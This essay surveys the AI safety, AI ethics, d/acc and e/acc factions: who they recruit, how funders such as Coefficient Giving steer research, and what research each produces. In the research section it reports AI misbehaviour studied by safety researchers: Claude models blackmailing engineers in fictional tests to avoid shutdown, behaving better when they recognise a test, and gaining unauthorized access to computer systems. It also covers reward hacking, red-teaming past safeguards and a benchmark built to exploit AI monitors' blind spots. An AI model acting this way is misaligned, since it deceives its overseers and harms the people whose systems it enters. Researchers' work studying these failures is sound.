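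The 2024 survey, the best guide to who effective altruists are, found that 68.8% of respondents were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. About 70% leaned left, 4.5% leaned right, and most of the rest were centrists or libertarians. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Nobody knows the movement's true composition, and less committed members were probably less likely to respond. The survey also includes people who work on poverty or animal welfare, so AI safety researchers may differ from these averages.

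These characteristics may affect which questions researchers ask, because people tend to notice problems they have met themselves. Joy Buolamwini, for example, began to study face analysis after a program failed to detect her dark-skinned face. A field with few women or people from poorer countries will have fewer such experiences to draw on. The choice of questions may also affect who joins the field. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women hold technical jobs in AI safety. The article suggests that one reason may be the field's low interest in present social and economic harms.

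Discrimination and corporate power remain marginal topics in AI safety, even though a largely left-leaning group might be expected to care about them, so demographics cannot be the whole explanation. What recruits studied probably matters more. Ahmed found that they came mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. People with this training are well prepared to ask whether a model will behave as intended, but few have studied how a welfare office or a police force would use it. Recruits also usually join because they already worry about catastrophe.

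The profile of people who join effective altruism is changing slowly. More recent cohorts include higher shares of women and of people who are not white. They also joined at an older age, about 28 on average compared with 25 in the earliest cohorts. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024.

### How the other factions recruit

Researchers usually enter AI ethics through a degree. Ahmed, for example, completed a doctorate at Berkeley's School of Information in 2022, held a postdoctoral position at Princeton, and had fellowships at the AI Now Institute and the advocacy group Upturn, according to the podcast Computer Says Maybe. A student on this path learns from a supervisor, presents papers at conferences such as FAccT, and may move between universities and advocacy groups.

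AI safety and AI ethics gained new research centers at about the same time. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at Berkeley, to August 2016 and the AI Now Institute to November 2017. But *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) notes that AI safety still had no independent conference by early 2021, and its researchers met at workshops within larger machine learning conferences. This made forums and private programs more important for newcomers to AI safety. The academic route has its own barriers, since a doctorate takes years and supervisors decide whom to accept. Its recruits are also hard to count, because many people who study AI's effects on work or politics, including Ahmed, do not describe their subject as AI ethics.

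Supporters of e/acc meet on X (formerly Twitter), at parties and through startups. Someone who wants to act on its ideas can join or found a company without needing a fellowship or an academic mentor. Startups hire people to build their products, so e/acc can bring engineers into AI without giving them shared research problems.

Supporters of d/acc find recruits through cryptocurrency networks, grants for open technology, and residencies where people live and work together for several weeks. Buterin tried this kind of residency with Zuzalu, a two-month gathering in Montenegro in spring 2023, before he proposed d/acc. The incubator that the MATS alumnus joined belongs to Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses. In that case d/acc gained someone whom an AI safety program had already trained. The evidence for both accelerationist movements is mostly anecdotal, so it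 is hard to tell how many people they have moved into research.

### The charge of insularity

Critics argue that AI safety recruits too much from its own circle. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, has made this argument even though it partly belongs to the same network and gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. It describes a community where researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving, and where colleagues are often friends or partners. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has hired people from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Alex Altair, who recently chose staff for a small research group, told Transformer that hiring people he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting strangers. Excessive insularity was also among the most common complaints in a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about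 two years before Transformer's second article.

A preference for insiders can arise without anyone intending it, as the admissions data from MATS show. For applicants to experimental research, half of the total score came from research skills. MATS multiplied that half by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched their intended work, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants both earned 8 out of 10 for research skills, the one with directly matching experience would therefore get 4 points towards their total, and the one with distant experience would get 2.4. This is reasonable for a program that lasts only 12 weeks, but it puts people from other fields at a disadvantage. A reference from an AI safety organization also helped applicants more than any other kind, though it only modestly predicted how mentors later rated them.

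*New talent is coming to AI safety* found similar obstacles in 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people who run organizations or recruit for them. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented.

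Recruiters have a serious argument for checking candidates' values. *casebash's Shortform*, on an effective altruist forum, discusses three people who left an organization concerned with AI risk for a project that casebash thought would speed up AI. Such departures damage trust, and a donor may conclude that the organization did more harm than good by training them. This justifies asking candidates what they would do with dangerous knowledge, but not which conferences they have been to, because an insider can give the right answers and still leave for a company that builds more powerful AI.

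Interest from outside the movement has grown. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. MATS has also advertised on a mailing list for computational linguists, who have no particular connection to effective altruism. One organization received 670 applications for a single post. These figures are for applicants, and a program can attract thousands of outsiders while still admitting mostly people with the right contacts. Insularity is therefore a stronger criticism of how programs select people than of how they reach them.

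Some of the newcomers furthest from effective altruism don't do research. John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore, says he knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sherman now runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program, trains people to make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. These newcomers make the movement's public advocates more varied, but most of the people who choose its research problems still come through the older route.

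## How money carries priorities into research

Coefficient Giving funds many of the programs through which people enter AI safety, including MATS and BlueDot Impact, and many of the organizations that later employ them. A large funder can therefore influence who does research and what they study without telling anyone what to conclude.

### How a funder steers

Funders convey their priorities most visibly through calls for proposals that list the topics they want. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months in 2025, for anything from credits for using AI models to the creation of new organizations. Open Philanthropy's guide to the call described 21 research directions and about a hundred example projects. A researcher with several ideas has good reason to submit the one closest to an example. The directions still ranged widely, from adversarial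 testing to theory, and Open Philanthropy invited readers to criticize its priorities.

Funders also shape research by declining to support some subjects. By 2024 Open Philanthropy had decided against funding most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how rational agents reason and choose. According to a guess in the forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, groups outside Open Philanthropy's scope could approach donors holding only about 25% of the philanthropic money. Those groups then faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in a recent round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. These are one person's estimates, but it is plausible that when the largest donor declines a subject, everyone working on it has to compete for the remaining donors' money.

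Some funding gaps are not deliberate. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of qualified staff had held back its grants for a year or two, and that his team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was slow to act on its view that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable.

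A funder that cannot find the project it wants can help create an organization to do it. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes recruiting founders as part of the job. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the example of Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician. He received $10 million to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after first talking to him. In September 2026, Coefficient opened *Project Tailwind*, a general call for people willing to found safety organizations. A new organization can affect a field for longer than a single project because it keeps hiring and training people to work on its agenda.

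Redwood Research is probably the clearest case of a funded organization changing what others study. It developed AI control, a set of methods meant to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to get around them. The British government's AI Security Institute now works on the subject too. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support." Berger has an interest in saying so, and his answer credits philanthropy in general rather than Coefficient in particular. SFF had also funded Redwood, which might have survived at a smaller size without its largest donor.

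Fellowships influence people while they are choosing a specialty. Coefficient has paid for doctoral scholarships and for researchers to change careers, and the Future of Life Institute runs a fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin for doctoral students and postdocs who study existential safety. Someone who accepts such funding may spend years on the topic and then look for work in it.

Donated computing power favors research that needs computers, and often research that uses the donor's own product. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers people studying the safety of models that anyone can download up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. These credits do little for a researcher who wants to interview patients or welfare claimants. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in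 AI safety and ethics, who named lack of time, funding and access to participants as the main obstacles to research with people. Tests that use fixed questions or simulated users are cheaper. The technical researchers in the survey also tended to value studies of people less, so money only partly explains the choice of method.

Who reviews grants also matters. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world made AI safety grants. If they directed $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for applicants and donors, notes that Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications. A typical grant there now needs the approval of one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This speeds up decisions but also makes them depend heavily on whom those two people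 know and trust.

Some of the money passes through a second set of reviewers from the same circle. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, runs a grant program with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to its page *Grantmaking*, it considers only researchers nominated by established experts, because it cannot evaluate more. FAR.AI also receives grants itself, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, SFF and the foundation Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. Nomination saves time but overlooks people nobody in the network has met, which is also the usual complaint about hiring in AI safety.

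### From $30 million to $1 billion a year

Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI, then a young nonprofit, $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The sum was large for its time, since even six years later Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on all of AI safety, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a forum post updated in January 2025. OpenAI has since become one of the leading builders of the technology its donor worried about. Early money can help establish an organization, but it doesn't give the donor lasting control over what the organization does.

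The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. It gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety by August, about 70% of what Open Philanthropy spent on the field in all of 2023. It closed in November when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, and recipients had to return many donations made after August 11. Researchers could therefore lose funding, even money they had already received, for reasons unrelated to their work.

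Tallinn's support has lasted longer, although the amount varies from year to year. SFF gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, $13.2 million in 2024 and around $35 million in 2025, and planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Tallinn also has a public list of priorities, so applicants can see which ideas the fund's main donor favors. Many are restrictions on AI, such as data center certification, speed limits on development, liability laws and off-switches. Others are constructive, such as AI healthcare technology and controls built into computer chips.

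Coefficient's giving has grown much faster. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people, and it expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* compares Coefficient with other funders, using a broader count that puts its 2025 total at $400 million.

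| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient accounts for about 75% of the 2025 sums and 57% of those expected in 2026, so the field may become less dependent on it even as its budget grows. Several of the 2026 figures are rough. The figure for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is extrapolated from its first six months, and the OpenAI Foundation figure is a guess at how much of a $1 billion budget will go to AI safety. Some money may also be counted twice, because funders give to each other. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller donor to individual researchers,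 got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

Coefficient's money now comes from more people. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a center for research on philanthropy, that other donors provided more than $200 million of Coefficient's giving in 2025. That was roughly a fifth of its total for all causes, which include global health and farm animals. New donors do less to change Coefficient's priorities if they rely on the same staff to choose grants.

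Coefficient has also begun to make much larger grants. It gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, and its staff have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient had given it in the previous four years.

The largest AI safety grant is Coefficient Giving's $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 and led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Its staff will use AI to help produce mathematical theory and careful experiments on alignment. They hope either to justify greater confidence in alignment methods or to find out why the problem is hard. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is unconditional, while the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work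 needs. Coefficient is the only funder for now, and the process took six weeks from the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) puts the grant at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit.

The best primary estimate of philanthropic spending on AI safety and security in 2024 comes from Coefficient, which judged it to be about a twentieth of the $9 billion to $15 billion that philanthropists spent on climate in 2023. That implies $450 million to $750 million for the whole field. The Resolution grant is 21% to 36% of that amount, and its unconditional part is 14% to 24%.

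The true share could be higher. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* adds up individual grant programs to only $111.2 million for 2024, less than the Resolution grant. This count is certainly too low, because it records $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, which itself reports $168 million. Using the larger figure raises the total to about $216 million, which would make the Resolution grant 74% of it. The remaining gap between the two estimates may come from policy work and unpublished grants. Resolution will also presumably spend the money over several years, while the estimates cover one. Even by the largest estimate of the field's size, a single donor gave one new organization about a fifth of what all philanthropists had spent on AI safety two years earlier.

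How much new research the grant buys depends on whom Resolution hires. It intends to pay well above the norm for universities and nonprofits. If it hires people who would otherwise have worked on AI capabilities or in unrelated fields, there will be more alignment research. If it hires mainly from other safety groups, the grant will mostly move researchers from their current topics to Resolution's.

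### Money from AI company shares

Much larger sums may come from the AI companies. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, worth about $112 billion at that price. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledges are not legally binding. The company's filing for the share sale describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when.

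They also cannot sell most of their shares yet. Their lockup, the period after an offering when existing owners may not sell, lasts up to 365 days from November 18, 2026, but could end sooner, after the company reports its third-quarter 2027 results. The founders may be able to sell some of their shares after about 180 days, in May 2027. Most other holders have a lockup of up to 180 days.

Separately, about half of Anthropic's employees take part in a program that matches the shares they pledge to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. Using a price of $95 a share, TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's contribution at $53 billion. Some of this will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend gifts to charities. The law doesn't require these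 accounts to pay out a minimum amount each year.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund and ruled out using them for political giving. The fund may do little for independent safety research. Anthropic says its work on safety and interpretability will continue inside the company, and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, possibly including help for workers affected by AI (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

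So none of these sums is a budget for AI safety, but even 1% of the founders' pledge, valued at the offer price, would roughly equal what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of their new AI wealth each year, American philanthropy would gain around $40 billion a year across all causes. Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to handle a large part of this money, though Berger rejects the idea that it is the "Anthropic Foundation".

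Funders are already acting on the expectation of new money. Coefficient says it is expanding partly so that organizations will be ready to use the money when it arrives, since hiring takes time. If the money never comes, some of those organizations will have to shrink.

Stan (2026) also warns, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' market value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who founded the grant platform Manifund, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. A fall of that size from the offer price would reduce the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, several apparently separate donors could have to cut back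 at once. Dependence on AI wealth does not by itself establish capture, because a donor can lose money without ever having tried to influence a result.

### Money for the other factions

AI ethics has no dominant donor like Coefficient, so its funding is harder to add up. Large American foundations provide much of the philanthropic money. In November 2023 ten of them, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, announced more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. In October 2025 a similar group launched Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Only part of it is for research, because the commitment also covers education, culture and advocacy.

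Governments and companies also fund research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon jointly planned to spend $20 million on research into fairness in AI, beginning in 2019. In 2022 the British research funding agency announced £117 million for centers to train doctoral students in AI. The priorities included "responsible and trustworthy" AI, health and defense. More recently, Anthropic committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labor market. AI ethics, as usually defined, covers this subject, but researchers who value independence from the industry, as DAIR's founders did, may not want the money.

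These figures probably understate the resources of AI ethics relative to AI safety, because many ethics researchers are paid university salaries, which do not appear in a list of grants. An independent safety nonprofit, by contrast, may have to raise its entire budget from donors.

The two fields' funders are also not fully separate. In 2026 Coefficient invited proposals on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, and expected to spend $10 million to $30 million. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) specifies that the money is for research, policy and related work, not for building new AI health tools. An effective altruist funder is thus paying for work on social effects, but the $30 million maximum is only about 3% of its expected AI safety commitments for the year.

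Buterin is the main donor associated with d/acc, but he made his largest AI-related gift before he proposed the idea. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency with a nominal value of more than $600 million. Selling so much of a little-traded currency lowers its price, and a reader of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* guessed that the institute might get half that amount and spend $30 million a year. The post estimated that the institute's AI safety grants in 2024 came to $5 million. The gift is therefore weak evidence of how much money is available for d/acc, and it went to an organization better known for wanting to pause AI.

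More money goes to d/acc's priorities than to work that uses the name. The first topic on Thinking Machines Lab's list is whether developers can train models to improve at defensive tasks, such as detecting attacks, without improving as much at offensive ones. This is almost exactly Buterin's idea of differential development. The OpenAI Foundation includes biosecurity and cybersecurity in its program on AI resilience. The idea is older than d/acc, so neither organization necessarily took it from Buterin.

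Supporters of e/acc rely on venture capital, which funds companies in return for part ownership. The venture firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $15 billion to invest in many industries. Extropic, the hardware company run by e/acc's founder, Guillaume Verdon, raised $14.1 million in its first large round in 2023. A startup may do original research, but it has less reason than a university to publish what it learns. Most venture investment in AI would have happened without e/acc, because investors expected to make money. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the movement, yet by January 2025 investors had put more than $11 billion into OpenAI and more than $7 billion into Anthropic.

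Philanthropists fund faster AI progress too. Schmidt Sciences appears in lists of AI safety funders, but it puts more of its AI money into beneficial uses and accelerating capabilities than into safety. A single project can also have donors and investors with different sympathies. Theorem develops methods for proving mathematically that AI-written code does what it should. It began as a research nonprofit supported by Coefficient and later became a startup backed by Y Combinator, whose president, Garry Tan, had adopted the e/acc label.

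### Governments and companies outside the factions

Some of the money for technical safety work comes from institutions that belong to no faction. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, and has since chosen the first 60 grantees and raised the total funding to £27 million. The program spreads a much smaller sum than Resolution's over many more research groups, with an average of £450,000 each if those 60 shared all of it. Its partners include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences.

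The NSF announced $20 million for research on safe AI systems in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of this, so a faction can help fund even a government program. But the NSF's description of the program focused on failures under unfamiliar conditions and ways to inspect a model's internal logic, which interest engineers whether or not they worry about extinction.

AI companies also fund outside research. In late 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced $10 million for research on testing models and finding their weaknesses. OpenAI offered another $10 million for subjects such as interpretability and scalable oversight. The companies chose topics that were useful for their own products and that many effective altruists also wanted to support.

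AI companies' spending on their own safety research is harder to estimate. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture together spent $32 million a year on it, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate multiplies the number of safety staff by an average salary, then doubles the result to cover other costs. It was probably too low even when it was made, because these companies use far more computing power than the nonprofits on which the doubling is based.

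In the 2024 count, with Open Philanthropy's contribution corrected, the NSF and company grant programs provided about 11% of the total. Adding $32 million for company research raises that figure to 22%. Including universities would raise it further, since many academics study robustness and transparency. By one rough calculation cited in the same post, academics contribute about as much to AI safety as effective altruism does, though the result depends heavily on how much of their work counts as relevant to advanced AI. Donors linked to effective altruism therefore dominate philanthropic funding for AI safety, but they pay for a much smaller share of all the research that makes AI systems safer.

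## What research each faction produces

Grants can fund research on a faction's concerns only after someone has turned those concerns into problems that researchers can work on. People in AI safety and AI ethics did this in the second half of the 2010s, and both fields now have established methods. Supporters of d/acc mostly group existing technologies under a common aim. Supporters of e/acc build products and hardware but have no research program on safety.

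### AI safety: from wrong goals to training and tests

Much AI safety research begins with the fear that a system will pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Public discussion of this fear once centered on superintelligent machines. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that such extreme scenarios led to needless speculation. They wrote instead about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. They chose five problems that researchers could already study in experiments, and illustrated each with an office cleaning robot:

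- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep lost phones, and it cannot ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
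- Distributional shift: the robot applies habits it learned in an office to a factory, where they are dangerous.

Side effects and reward hacking occur because the designer specified the wrong goal. Oversight is difficult even when the designer knows the right goal, because checking every decision is impractical. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause accidents even if the goal is correct, because the system has not yet learned enough.

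These problems are harder than they look. Penalizing the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, to prevent side effects, would also make it try to stop other people from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is unsafe for a robot carrying a heavy box. Limiting the robot's influence over its surroundings is also difficult. By one standard measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

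*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several AI safety problems into small test environments. Two learning algorithms became good at collecting the visible reward but failed the tests with badly specified goals, as expected, since neither was designed to handle them.

Researchers now study similar failures in language models that can use tools. A persistent difficulty in alignment training is distributional shift, in which good behavior may not carry over to situations the model has not met before. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe what Anthropic did after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat and had not prepared the models to act on their own with tools.

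Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in scenarios similar to the test, but its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%. They then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

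Training directly on test-like scenarios lowered the measured rate without reducing misbehavior in separate audits, so a developer who relied on the test could mistake an unsafe model for a safe one. The advice conversations are stronger evidence because they differ so much from the test. Still, Anthropic tested its own models in invented situations, and a rate near zero there does not establish how a model will behave in ordinary use.

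A written description of a model's intended values can also affect the values it adopts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing such a description before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description their documents discussed.

Interpretability research can show when a good test result is misleading. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first appeared to show no misalignment in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's interpretability team found that the model had recognized when it was being tested and behaved much better when it did. Some of these methods are now useful in pre-release checks. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* recommends one such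 tool as a source of hypotheses, provided auditors confirm them independently.

A model may be capable of behavior very different from what it usually shows, so capability testers have to provoke that behavior. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that in red-teaming, testers pose as ill-intentioned users and try to get around the model's safeguards. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed one proves much less, since a more skillful tester might have succeeded.

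Researchers also test AI monitors, the systems that watch other AI systems. In May 2026 Anthropic published SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts designed to exploit their blind spots. Anthropic has also assessed four real-world incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other people's computer systems.

AI now does part of this research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude, without human help, trained models to score higher on public alignment tests. This could speed up the work considerably, but it makes good tests more important, because an automated researcher may find ways to raise a score without making the model safer.

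The faction's concerns account for only part of the research on safe AI. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which are ordinary engineering problems. Their search ended in November 2023 and excluded the forums where many alignment researchers publish.

### AI ethics: from unequal treatment to audits and documents

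AI ethics researchers often start with evidence that a system treats some people worse than others. A bias audit tests for this by comparing how well the system works for different groups. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the best-known audits, tested face analysis programs.

In two existing collections of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries partly because many of the members were women. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale. The researchers could then compare darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

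The choice of photographs matters because a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one group. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of one older collection and 21.3% of the new one. If a program misjudges 34.7% of them, the highest rate in the study, those mistakes add 1.5 percentage points to its overall error rate on the older collection and 7.4 points on the new one.

The audit was limited to two genders, which the researchers assigned from names, titles and appearance. The portraits were also well lit and carefully posed, so the programs may have made more mistakes on everyday photographs.

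Outsiders can usually audit a system only after its release, so AI ethics researchers also want developers to disclose more from the start. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues borrowed an idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its test results and recommended uses. A dataset's datasheet records why people created it, what it contains, how they collected and labeled it, and which uses are unsuitable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet.

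*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar record for trained models, one or two pages long. A model card describes what the model is for, what people should not use it for, and how well it performs for different groups and combinations of groups. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google.

Mitchell and colleagues show why combinations matter with a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were all White, and the Black people it hired for factory jobs were all men. Separate figures for race and sex would have looked acceptable even though Black women had no chance of a job.

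Model cards depend on the developer's honesty. The proposal allows companies to keep proprietary details private, and a company can disclose a flaw without fixing it.

Auditors also have to decide what counts as fair. One simple measure is the selection rate, the share of each group that a system selects. Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply for a job, and a program chooses 40 men and 24 women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, a difference of 10 percentage points, and the women's rate is 0.75 times the men's. For the rates to be equal, the program would have to choose 32 women. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit of selection rates and publish a summary, according to *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying what AI agents claim.

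But equal selection rates do not guarantee equal treatment. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 80 female applicants are qualified. The program chooses 40 qualified men, but it picks 32 women at random, about 16 of whom are qualified. Both selection rates are 40%, yet 80% of qualified men get an interview and only about 40% of qualified women do. Researchers can measure both kinds of inequality, but people still have to decide which one matters more.

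Audits and documents mostly leave developers in charge. In participatory design, the people a system will affect help decide what it should do, and sometimes whether to build it. Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* for a more participatory process because the question "safety for whom?" has no single answer. A hiring system can benefit people in general and still regularly harm a particular group. Participation is harder to measure than an error rate, and a company can consult people and then ignore them.

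Other researchers study whose values a model expresses. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compares the range of answers from PaLM, an older Google model, with people's answers to the World Values Survey in different countries. PaLM's answers on whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbors were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. Johnson wants researchers to use such tests to describe a model's values without judging which values are correct, whereas alignment researchers usually choose a standard and train the model to meet it.

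### d/acc: sorting technologies by attack and defense

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin observes that some technologies make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them. He attributes the survival of Switzerland's decentralized government partly to mountains that make the country hard to invade. He wants inventors to build technology that gives defenders similar advantages.

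He divides defensive technologies by what they protect. In the physical world, they provide either large-scale protection, such as infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, or protection against disease. In the digital world, cyber defense covers cases where people can easily agree on who the attacker is, such as a theft of cryptocurrency. Information defense covers cases where they often can't, such as a disputed political rumor.

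Buterin acknowledges that some technologies are hard to classify. Nuclear weapons favor attack, but he regards nuclear power as neutral. A program that finds security flaws is a difficult case because developers can use it to fix software and criminals can use it to break in. Its effect depends partly on who gets it first and how quickly they act.

The biosecurity work is the most concrete. Balvi, an organization funded by a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, supports air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests and new vaccines. It requires the projects it funds to be open source, so that anyone can inspect and copy the results. These measures would help against natural and engineered diseases, and are worth having even if AI never becomes dangerous.

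Buterin promotes formal verification as a way to make software secure. A developer writes a precise statement of what a program should do, then proves mathematically that the program always does it. Ordinary testing covers only some of the situations that may arise. Buterin also promotes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove one fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. Cryptocurrency developers already need such tools because a single flaw can cost users their money. Buterin hopes the tools will also protect computers from attacks by advanced AI.

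Verification could also help enforce limits on AI. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin describes industrial AI chips that would stop working unless they received signatures from three international bodies every week. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so a government could not keep its own military computers running while everyone else's stopped.

Most of the research on defensive technology would probably exist without d/acc. Buterin writes that many people at d/acc's first major event, in 2024, had already worked on their technologies for years and were becoming more aware of one another. The "def/acc" program at Entrepreneur First is a more direct result. According to 80,000 Hours, the program pays founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies.

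### e/acc: open models and hardware

Supporters of e/acc favor open models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, because no company or government can then decide who uses AI. However, companies outside the movement developed well-known open models such as Google's Gemma and those of the French company Mistral, so e/acc deserves little credit for them.

E/acc can more plausibly claim the hardware developed by Extropic, Guillaume Verdon's company. Ordinary chips suppress the random electrical noise in their circuits, but Extropic designs chips that use this noise to produce the random samples some AI methods need. The company hopes to make AI computing use much less energy. This is technical research, but it doesn't address AI safety.

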